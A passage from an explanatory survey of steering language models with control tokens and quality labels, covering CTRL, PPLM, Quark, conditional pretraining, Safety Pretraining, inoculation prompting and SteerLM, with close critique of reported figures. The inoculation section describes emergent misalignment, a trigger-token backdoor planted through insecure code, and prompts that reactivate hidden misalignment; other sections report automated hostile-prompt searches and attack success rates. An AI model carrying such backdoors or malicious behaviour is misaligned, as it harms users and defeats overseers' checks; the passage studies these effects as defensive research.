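PPLM's lead is also doubtful. It was so slow that Gehman and colleagues tested it on a tenth as many prompts and generated 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the 23% for further training on clean text would drop to about 10% with 10 continuations. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true figure is somewhere between 10% and 23%, and PPLM's 17% could be better or worse. PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2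 with narrower sampling. *DExperts* (2021) later compared the two methods on non-toxic prompts and found the reverse order, with 51.8% of prompts leading to toxic text with PPLM and 36.0% after further training on clean text.

Gehman and colleagues also ran CTRL. Without a prompt, CTRL with the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the other models they tested. Of the non-toxic prompts, 44% led to a toxic continuation under the Wikipedia code and 50% under "Links", the code for general web pages. The Wikipedia code is a setting of the full CTRL model, which had also learned from Reddit, but Gehman and colleagues treated it as a model trained only on Wikipedia and found the small difference surprising. A prompt of half a sentence from the web was evidently enough to outweigh most of the code's effect.

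All these figures depend on Perspective API, which overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, its ratings matched the researchers' own judgement 80% of the time.

### Bias under three of CTRL's codes

In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) ran a simpler comparison, changing only the code and keeping the model and prompts the same. They collected 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, actors, ethnic groups, religions and political ideologies. CTRL continued them under three codes: "Wikipedia"; "Opinion", which stands for a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds; and "Thought", which stands for a forum of passing observations.

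The two Reddit codes, "Thought" and "Opinion", made the text more emotional, both positively and negatively. They also made it slightly more toxic, though fewer than 0.5% of texts were toxic under any code. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that this reflects the sources, since people on social media write to express opinions. They also measured regard, a classifier's judgement of whether a text portrays a group favourably or unfavourably. After prompts about African Americans, regard was negative in 25.0% of texts under "Wikipedia", 32.0% under "Thought" and 34.1% under "Opinion". For European Americans the figures were 25.1%, 31.8% and 33.2%. The choice of code changed the share of negative texts by up to about nine points, while the difference between the two groups was less than one point under each code.

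The share of texts expressing fear was higher after prompts about Islam than after prompts about Christianity, and the gap widened from 3.2 points under "Wikipedia" to 4.6 under "Opinion" and 6.2 under "Thought". But only 639 prompts covered all seven religions, so these gaps are based on few texts.

The "Wikipedia" code produced the largest gender imbalance. In continuations about professions, the average ratio of male to female texts was 2.94 under "Wikipedia", 2.15 under "Thought" and 1.85 under "Opinion", against 2.29 in the original Wikipedia sentences. Dhamala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Reddit codes produced the more polarised text on gender too, which these ratios don't support. Anyone who chose the "Wikipedia" code for its calm tone would also have got a somewhat larger gender imbalance than Wikipedia's own.

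### Cost, flexibility and strength

PPLM took 14 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. At that speed, Gehman and colleagues' full test of 2.5 million continuations would have taken one machine more than a year. A control token adds only one token to the input, but the model must first be trained once to use it. Control tokens therefore suit properties that many users will want repeatedly, while PPLM suits experiments with properties nobody anticipated.

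The original objection was somewhat overstated, because adding a new code does not require training a model from scratch. Gehman and colleagues added their two tokens to an already trained GPT-2, and Schiller and colleagues fine-tuned CTRL on their own codes. Both still needed thousands of labelled texts, whereas PPLM could work with just a list of words.

It remained unclear which method steers more strongly, because the tests varied the data, the model or the number of attempts along with the method. Tokens did well when the properties were known in advance. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) compared an adapted PPLM with models conditioned on a style, and the best performer worked much like a model with an added style token. The test covered 200 styles, according to *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020).

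These results reflect the models of the time. The versions of GPT-2 and CTRL tested had at most 1.6 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so a user could not expect to get a cheerful review or a polite answer just by asking for one.

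## From 2021: Labels that say how good or safe a text is

CTRL's star ratings recorded how much a customer liked a product, but a label can also record how good the text itself is. A scorer, usually automatic, rates each piece of training text, and the rating goes in front of the text as a quality label. The model trains on both good and bad text, and the user then selects the label for good text. A model trained on mixed data can therefore write like the best part of that data, as long as the scorer identifies that part correctly.

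### Asking for a high score

This approach has a close relative in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recordings of video games and simulated robots. They wrote each recording as a sequence

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action that followed. The label $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step $t$ to the end of the recording. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. At use, the user sets the first return to the total they want. After every action, the program subtracts the reward just earned and asks for the remainder.

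One example in the paper is finding the shortest path through a network of points. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the goal is reached, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps still needed. The training data are random walks, most of which take indirect routes. But from most points at least one walk reached the goal quickly, and asking for the highest possible return at each point selects the moves from those walks. The model finds optimal paths without training on expert demonstrations.

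A simpler approach is to discard the poor recordings and imitate the rest. On eight sets of simulated movement data, where 100 is expert level, imitating the best 10% scored 57 on average, training with return labels scored about 55 and imitating everything scored 40. Discarding did far worse when there was little data. Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available recordings for the Atari games. In Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score, imitating the best 10% scored 2.5, imitating everything scored 85 and training with return labels scored 106.

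Users can also ask for a higher return than any in the data. In the game Seaquest, such requests worked to some extent, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally set the first return above the theoretical maximum. No training example has a return that high, so the outcome depends on how the network happens to extend the pattern. A token that means "good" can't be raised in this way because it has no numeric scale to extend.

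Scores that are merely rare in the data have a different problem. Suppose that one text in a hundred is excellent, and that the scorer gives its top rating to 95% of the excellent texts and, by mistake, to 2% of the others. The share of excellent texts among those with the top rating is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.32.$$

A model that followed this label perfectly would write excellent text only a third of the time, because the scorer also gave the label to other texts by mistake. The rarer a quality is, the larger the share of its labels that are wrong.

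### Quark: sample, sort, retrain

High scores need not stay rare if the model writes new training data. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, started from the large version of GPT-2 and repeated a loop. For toxicity it ran as follows:

1. The model continues 85,000 prompts from the web, and Perspective API scores the continuations.
2. The program adds them to a pool, sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five groups of equal size (quantiles). Each group has its own token.
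3. The model trains on samples from all five groups, each with its group's token.
4. The model writes new continuations with the token of the best group, and the loop starts again.

For a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ with group token $r_k$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big).$$

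The first term is conditional training. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for predictions that differ from those of the original model $p_0$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

Each token covers a fifth of the pool, which avoids the imbalance that probably weakened the "nontoxic" token in the RealToxicityPrompts test. The labels are also relative. As the model improves, so does the pool, and a text has to be better to land in the best fifth. Toxicity fell during training even when the model was given the token for the worst group.

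Lu and colleagues tested Quark on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. With plain GPT-2, 52.0% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and 21.7% for GeDi. Perplexity, measured by a larger GPT-2, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark, but was 60.0 with GeDi.

When all the samples came from the original model, 18.3% of validation prompts still led to toxic text. The loop also works less well without the tokens. Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts left in its training data.

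*Quark* also reports how often CTRL produces the requested sentiment, a figure taken from *DExperts* that isn't in the CTRL paper. When positive text was requested but the prompt pulled towards negative text, 18.9% of CTRL's continuations were positive, compared with 46.6% of Quark's, so the prompt outweighed the label more often than not in both models.

Human raters found smaller differences in toxicity than Perspective API's scores showed. They compared single continuations and judged Quark's less toxic than plain GPT-2's in 21% of pairs, and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with a GPT-2 trained further on clean text, they judged each model's continuation less toxic in 12% of pairs, although the API's figures were 3.5% for Quark and 36.0% for the other model. Part of the discrepancy arises because the API's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, and a single one is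 seldom toxic. But Quark also optimised the same score that the test used, and it trains on the model's own writing, where that score is less reliable. Gehman and colleagues found 80% agreement on GPT-2's texts, compared with 88% on web documents.

### Good and bad sentences in pretraining

Quark repairs a model that has already learned to write toxic text. Korbak and colleagues instead used quality labels from the first step of pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the best amount for a model of that size. The text came from 1.95 million documents in a public collection called the Pile, or from 1.5 million files of Python code. The three tasks were these:

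| Task | Scorer | What makes a segment "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | a toxicity probability above 0.00056 |
| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a name recogniser | any item found |
| Following the Python style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks code | any violation |

A segment is a sentence or a line of code. Labelling each segment separately worked substantially better than using one label per document. Leaving around 1% of segments unlabelled slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

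A scorer can label more text "bad" than the task's name suggests. Scrubadub finds telephone and credit card numbers, but it also counts names of people, places and organisations. It would label a sentence about Napoleon in Paris "bad", so a model that avoids such sentences would avoid historical text as well as private data.

The model learns to predict the labels, so after a good sentence it could write "bad" and then produce a bad one. To prevent this, the program starts every text with "good" and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero. For toxicity and personal information, it also blocks further "good" tokens, so the whole text depends on the first label. For code, the model may write "good" before each new line, and the program deletes these tokens afterwards.

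Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

- Conditional training puts the labels into the text.
- Filtering drops documents whose average score is too low and repeats the others until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score, so that better segments count for more.
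- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model itself expected.

Conditional training reduced toxicity and personal information the most. The average toxicity score fell about thirteenfold, and personal information fell to 1.3 items per thousand characters. Filtering did better than conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The two regression methods helped little and made the models clearly less capable.

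The labels did little harm to capability on ordinary language. One measure of capability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, on 4,096 of GPT-3's own texts. For toxicity, conditional training beat the other four methods on both the toxicity score and this measure. For the other tasks, no method beat it on both. The labelled models were also slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning, they came closer to the ordinary models' performance on language tasks than models trained with the other methods did. Their texts were somewhat less varied. On programming problems, the ordinary model did better, and only filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

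Korbak and colleagues tested the models' resistance to hostile prompts by having another language model search for such prompts over ten rounds, building on the most successful ones. After the tenth round, the labelled models' scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models. But the labelled models' scores were still rising with no sign of levelling off, so the labels slow attackers down but don't stop them.

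### Labels from the start or only at the end

The usual practice is to pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards. Korbak and colleagues imitated this by training models normally for the first 50% or 90% of their training and using the labels only for the rest. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. (The paper gives the last run as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.) The hostile search also took ten rounds to bring the fully labelled model to the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

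They conclude that learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it works less well than learning the distinction from the beginning. The results fit this, but the fully labelled model also saw two to ten times as much labelled text, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from starting early. The shortest run was also handicapped because adding new tokens to a trained model made it worse for about 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of that run. They left RLHF out of the comparison because their attempts at it gave uncompetitive results.

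RLHF and quality labels are closer relatives than their training procedures suggest. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes alignment in general as Bayesian inference: the pretrained model is the prior, and human preferences are the evidence. A "good" label with threshold $t$ aims at

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)}{p(\text{good})} \;\text{ if } R(x) \ge t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

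while RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from the original model, aims at

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big).$$

Conditioning on the label does not change the odds of barely passing text relative to excellent text, while RLHF keeps favouring higher scores without limit. The label is therefore a less precise way to raise quality, but it also gives less of an advantage to text that the scorer mistakenly rates far too high.

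### From PaLM 2 to Safety Pretraining

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus takes effort and may be unnecessary. Google added toxicity control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2 (2023). Korbak and colleagues mention good results from this but give no figures.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a different kind of tag on models with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as Korbak and colleagues had used. Two classifiers rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating. They inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and left safe text untagged. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

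Tags are about twenty tokens apart, so an unsafe passage often begins before its first tag. This makes the tag a poor prefix, but the model is constantly trained to predict it, and the decoding method uses this prediction. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Safe Beam Search also estimates, for each candidate, the probability that the tag comes next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most probable of the rest. GeDi needed a second model to judge each possible token, but here one model both writes the text and estimates its label.

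The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Straight after pretraining, it was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for theirs. Instruction tuning with examples of refusals brought all models close to zero. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, and the differences returned:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after the mathematics |
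|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten versions of milder harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same with texts that explain why something is harmful | 20.0% |
| The full method, with tags | about 8% |

When Maini and colleagues used the tag only in instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They stress that this is almost four times the 8% they got with tagged pretraining. But the 8% matches the result of their full method, which also includes the rewritten text, refusals and explanations, and the 30% model had none of these in pretraining. It is fairer to compare each result with its own starting point. Tags in pretraining, perhaps with help from the search, cut the rate from 20.0% to 8%, and tags in fine-tuning cut it from 38.8%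 to 30%, so tagging in pretraining still lowers the rate more, but by a smaller margin.

### Label the bad text or delete it?

With unlimited data and perfect learning, filtering out bad text and labelling it would work equally well for a user who asks for good text. A model trained only on good text would learn $p(x \mid \text{good})$, and a model trained on labelled text would learn the same distribution for its "good" label. The argument for keeping bad text therefore depends on how far real training falls short of these ideal conditions.

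A model can learn useful things from bad text. A rude forum post about engines contains grammar and facts about engines, and the model stores what it learns from both labels in the same parameters. Deleting the post removes the grammar and facts from the training data too. Of the five methods Korbak and colleagues tested, filtering reduced capabilities the most for personal information and code style. Quark similarly became less fluent when it trained only on the best group, and the Atari player did worse when it imitated only the best games.

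A model also needs to learn how to continue after something bad. Suppose a thread contains an insult followed by a calm answer. Sentence-level labels mark the insult "bad" and the answer "good", so the model learns what a good sentence looks like after an insult. A filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the entire thread. If it removes such threads, the model may not encounter an insult until a user's prompt contains one. Maini and colleagues give this explanation for the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% when they kept only the safest text, but their filter also removed a good deal of ordinary knowledge, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

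Deleting bad examples works well when the good ones teach nearly everything the bad ones do. That was true of the robot recordings, which were plentiful, and probably of code style, since a well-spaced line of Python contains everything a badly spaced one does. Rewriting harmful text, as in the third row of the table, keeps some of the knowledge without the original wording.

The strongest reason to delete bad text instead of labelling it is that a model trained on the labelled text can still produce more of it. Anyone who controls the input tokens can ask for "bad". Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the vectors of the tokens for the worst groups before releasing a model, so that nobody can request those groups directly. But this would leave the other parameters unchanged, and a suggestive prompt might still produce the same behaviour.

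### Inoculation prompting: naming the fault and then leaving the name out

A label for bad text can also be an ordinary sentence. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin fine-tuning examples with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then omit the instruction when the model is used. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated English prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. Labelling the French half instead made it answer in Spanish.

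Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising to the model. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then lowers the loss from $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. With so little loss left, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

The label must therefore already mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish and "You are Alice" with capital letters, then training it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as the plain instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than the one about capitals. An arbitrary control token can evidently serve as an inoculation once training has given it a meaning, though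 not reliably.

The method is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A sentence that mentioned writing code but not the fault had no such effect. The method also worked against a hidden trigger. The training data held 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a special token and 6,000 secure ones whose requests didn't. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only after "an unusual token" kept the trigger from working, although it didn't name the token.

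The method relies on the bad behaviour appearing only with its label, but the behaviour sometimes appears without the label. In tests by Tan and colleagues, inoculated models very rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for harmless prompts unlike the one used in training. Those prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or a version fine-tuned on secure code, so the misalignment came from training on the insecure code. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation sentence as a learned trigger, so restoring or paraphrasing the sentence can reactivate the behaviour.

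*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine misaligned behaviour to prompts containing a newly invented token, which no user would type by accident. The token appeared in sentences describing the assistant's surroundings. Misaligned behaviour still occurred under prompts without the token. Replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the sentence often brought it out, though results varied widely between training runs. The negated sentence still contained the token, and the model apparently responded more to the token's presence than to the sentence's meaning.

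## From 2023: SteerLM and fine-tuning on rated attributes

Quark's tokens ranked texts on one scale, and the developer set them to the best value when using the model. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) instead put seven ratings in front of each response, so that a user could request a helpful answer with plenty of humour and no violence. They offered the method, which uses only supervised fine-tuning, as a substitute for RLHF. They objected that a reward model usually reduces everything people value to one number, which users can't adjust later. They also found reinforcement learning awkward to run, because the model has to keep generating new responses during training.

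### One response through four steps

The ratings come from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers rated the responses. Each response has 13 ratings between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. They converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9. They dropped ratings such as hate speech and personal information because they saw no reason for a user to raise those ratings.

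Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the response is "Seven minutes. Don't peek, eggs are shy." The volunteers rate its quality at 0.67 and its humour at 0.78, which become 6 and 7 in the attribute label. With the other five ratings, the label might read `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:7,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:6,not_appropriate:0`.

Step 1 trains the attribute prediction model, a language model that reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and writes the label $v$. Its loss is

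$$-\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Only the label's tokens count towards this loss. In the example, the model learns to write the string above after reading the question and the answer.

In step 2, this model rates all the training data. Its ratings replace the volunteers' ratings in OpenAssistant's 48,800 conversations and add ratings to 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset that records only which of two responses people preferred. The egg response might now get 7 for quality and 6 for humour. Volunteers differ in how strict they are and sometimes misread their instructions, whereas a single model at least applies the same standard throughout.

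Step 3 is conditional training. A fresh copy of the base model reads the prompt and the label and learns to predict the response:

$$-\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}).$$

The egg question comes first, then the label with its 7 and 6, then the joke about shy eggs. Each response in a conversation has its own label directly before it, so a user can change the settings between turns. The label's tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model never learns to choose a label and somebody has to supply one.

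In step 4, the model produces extra training data. Dong and colleagues list every combination of ratings that occurs in the data with a quality of 9. They pick combinations at random and generate several responses to each training prompt. For the egg question, the model might receive a label with quality 9 and humour 6, and answer with clear instructions but no joke. The attribute prediction model might then give this response 8 for quality and 1 for humour. A second round of fine-tuning uses the new response $y'$ with the label $v''$ that it actually received:

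$$-\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p_\phi(y'_t \mid x, v'', y'_{<t}).$$

This loss does not use the requested 9 and 6, so a response that missed its target is still a correct example of an 8 and a 1. The procedure resembles Quark's loop of sampling, scoring and retraining, but runs only once.

### Higher scores and longer answers

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a 43-billion-parameter model and to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They tested both on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 questions on subjects from history to programming. For these tests, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. GPT-4 scored each answer alongside a rival model's, giving both a score from 1 to 10.

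They also turned comparisons between models into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Twelve volunteers with university education and a coding background ranked the answers of three models.

| Model | GPT-4's marks relative to ChatGPT 3.5 | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Elo, human judges | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
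| SteerLM 43B | 104.2% | 1139 | 1040 | 1,906 |
| SteerLM 13B | 102.6% | 1110 | – | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | 102.4% | 1065 | 977 | 1,648 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100% | 1023 | 981 | 1,193 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.2% | 1001 | – | 1,417 |
| OpenAssistant LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 94.2% | 925 | – | 1,219 |
| OpenAssistant LLaMA 30B, fine-tuning only | 93.2% | 935 | – | 1,280 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90.1% | 800 | – | 842 |

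The 104.2% is the ratio of SteerLM's average mark, 8.20, to ChatGPT's, 7.87. With human judges, the ratings imply that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT in 59% of comparisons. But the 95% intervals (951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT) mostly overlap, so the lead could be due to chance.

Answer length could also explain SteerLM's lead. The three models with the longest answers scored highest, in the same order, and the model with the shortest answers came last. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers with many different words. They conclude that this bias was slight, because SteerLM led the next-best model by 74 points with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 with human judges.

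But the next-best model was Guanaco according to GPT-4 and ChatGPT according to the volunteers. SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT shrinks from 116 points with GPT-4 as judge to 59 with the volunteers. Its lead over Guanaco, whose answers were nearly as long as SteerLM's, shrinks only from 74 to 63. A length bias in GPT-4 would produce this pattern, and the volunteers may have had some of the same bias.

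### Where the score came from

Dong and colleagues also built the 43-billion-parameter model up one component at a time. The marks are GPT-4's totals over the 80 questions:

| Version | Model's marks | ChatGPT's marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAssistant, no labels | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7% |
| With the volunteers' ratings as labels | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2% |
| With extra fine-tuning on 3,400 top-rated responses | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
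| With predicted ratings in place of the volunteers' | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7% |
| With HH-RLHF and 910 examples about the model's identity | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7% |
| With step 4 | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |

Adding the labels produced by far the largest gain, 16.5 percentage points. Without them, the model had learned to imitate good and bad responses alike, and users had no way to specify which it should produce. A harder test would have compared SteerLM with the same base model trained without labels on only the best responses. Guanaco was trained on only OpenAssistant's best responses, and it reached 102.4%. SteerLM did better than Guanaco at every comparable size, but they used different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

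Replacing human ratings with predicted ones added 4.6 points. This supports the idea that a consistent rating model produces better labels than the inconsistent human ratings it was trained on.

The later gains are doubtful. When Dong and colleagues added HH-RLHF, their model's scores fell slightly. The ratio rose only because GPT-4 gave ChatGPT lower scores, which can happen when it reads the same answer next to a different model's answer. Step 4 added half a point. GPT-4's ratios varied by only 0.2 points when it scored the same answers again, but a new set of 80 questions could shift the result by more.

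### Turning up toxicity and humour

*One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which optimises a model towards one fixed preference, from controllability, which means that the output varies systematically with a user's settings. The Vicuna scores measure only alignment, because every answer came from the same setting. To test control, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations in which people had provoked a model into highly inappropriate responses. They gave SteerLM the opening messages under four toxicity settings and scored the answers with Perspective API:

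| Toxicity setting | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The toxicity scores rise with the setting but cover only a small part of their 0-to-1 scale. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic only if it scored at least 0.5. More than half of the increase comes between settings 0 and 3, so the upper two-thirds of the setting's range adds relatively little. ChatGPT, which has no such setting, scored 0.066. These scores are averages, so a few very toxic answers among many mild ones could produce the same figures.

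The training data may explain the narrow range. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF contain conversations with an assistant, so probably few of the responses are extremely toxic. If quality and helpfulness stayed at their usual 9, the label described responses that were toxic but also helpful and high-quality, which are even rarer. The model's output would probably be too polite for a game developer who needs an abusive villain, one of the uses that Dong and colleagues suggest.

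They tested humour on two prompts. When asked to tell a joke, the model told one with humour at 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or lower. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at settings up to 3. At 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" The setting can affect more than tone, since the model failed to provide a joke even at 6, which is well above the middle of the scale.

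### HelpSteer: ratings for each part of helpfulness

OpenAssistant's ratings had little to do with whether an answer was correct. Its volunteers had also written few prompts with long reference texts, and SteerLM was weak at tasks such as summarising and extracting information. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore collected new ratings in *HelpSteer*. About 200 paid annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity meant the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity meant the amount of detail.

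The annotators rated each response separately, which takes less work than comparing every pair. Dong and colleagues estimated that this reduces the work roughly tenfold. They count 6 pairs among four responses and 36 among nine, so rating responses individually reduces the number of judgements by a factor of 1.5 to 4. The rest of the claimed reduction would have to come from RLHF's need for new comparisons as the model improves.

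Wang and colleagues simplified the method. Their attribute prediction model outputs numbers directly instead of writing them as text, which worked better, and they dropped step 4 because it brought minimal gains. They used the new ratings only to train this prediction model. They then used it to label OpenAssistant's responses and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the labelled responses.

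On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the SteerLM model scored 7.54. A model trained on the same data without labels scored 6.29. RLHF with the HH-RLHF dataset scored 7.21 and took about five times as much compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, scored 6.98. These other models were trained without HelpSteer's ratings, so part of SteerLM's lead may come from the data.

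Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM's answers to those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's RLHF model, in 57.5% of comparisons. Llama 2 Chat wrote longer answers on MT-Bench, so length explains less of this result than it did in the first experiment.

Wang and colleagues also left out one attribute at a time and trained the model again. They found that removing an attribute made the model worse on the measure matching that attribute, and took this as evidence that SteerLM uses each one effectively. Their figures support this for only two of the five attributes:

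| Attribute | Measure | All attributes | Without this attribute | Largest drop from removing another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | MT-Bench mark | 7.54 | 7.17 | 6.92 (correctness) |
| Correctness | TruthfulQA score | 0.561 | 0.547 | 0.522 (verbosity) |
| Coherence | Perplexity, lower is better | 2.88 | 2.97 | 3.72 (verbosity) |
| Complexity | School grade level | 8.66 | 8.02 | 8.27 (coherence) |
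| Verbosity | Length in characters | 1,193 | 1,022 | 1,086 (helpfulness) |

For perplexity, the last column gives the largest rise. Only for complexity and verbosity did removing an attribute's label affect its own measure more than removing any other label. Removing the correctness label hurt truthfulness less than removing the verbosity label, and removing the coherence label also hurt its own measure less than removing the verbosity label. Removing the helpfulness label lowered the MT-Bench score less than removing any of the other four labels.

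Verbosity and complexity are also the two attributes that Wang and colleagues tried to steer. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1, much less than the difference between a beginner's text and an expert's. But the reading-level formula uses only word and sentence length, so it may miss part of the effect. When asked "What is gravity?", the model wrote a sentence about planets and tides at the low complexity setting and mentioned the curvature of spacetime at the high one.

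### SteerLM 2.0: training towards the requested ratings

Fine-tuning on labelled responses teaches a model which responses go with which labels. At no point does it check that a new response earns the ratings in its label. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, accordingly criticised the original SteerLM for not explicitly enforcing the requested attributes. Their remedy, SteerLM 2.0, starts from Bayes' rule:

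$$p(y \mid x, v) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p(v \mid x, y')\, p(y' \mid x)}.$$

The attribute prediction model gives $p(v \mid x, y)$, and a model fine-tuned without labels gives $p(y \mid x)$. PPLM and GeDi used the product of two such probabilities while generating text. SteerLM 2.0 instead trains a model $q_\theta$ to match the product, so no second model has to run during generation.

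The attribute prediction model outputs a single number for each attribute, but the formula requires a probability for every rating. Wang and colleagues spread each prediction over the ratings with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1. After rescaling, the distribution for a predicted rating of 3 out of 4 has a standard deviation of about a third of a point.

They then minimise the KL divergence between the target and the model,

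$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, v) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, v)}{q_\theta(y \mid x, v)}.$$

Training changes only $q_\theta$, so this amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, v) \log q_\theta(y \mid x, v).$$

This is the loss of step 3 again, but averaged over responses from the target distribution instead of responses that happen to be in a dataset. Nobody can sample from the target directly, because the denominator in Bayes' rule runs over every possible response. The program therefore samples $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the original SteerLM model, $q_0$, and corrects for the difference with weights:

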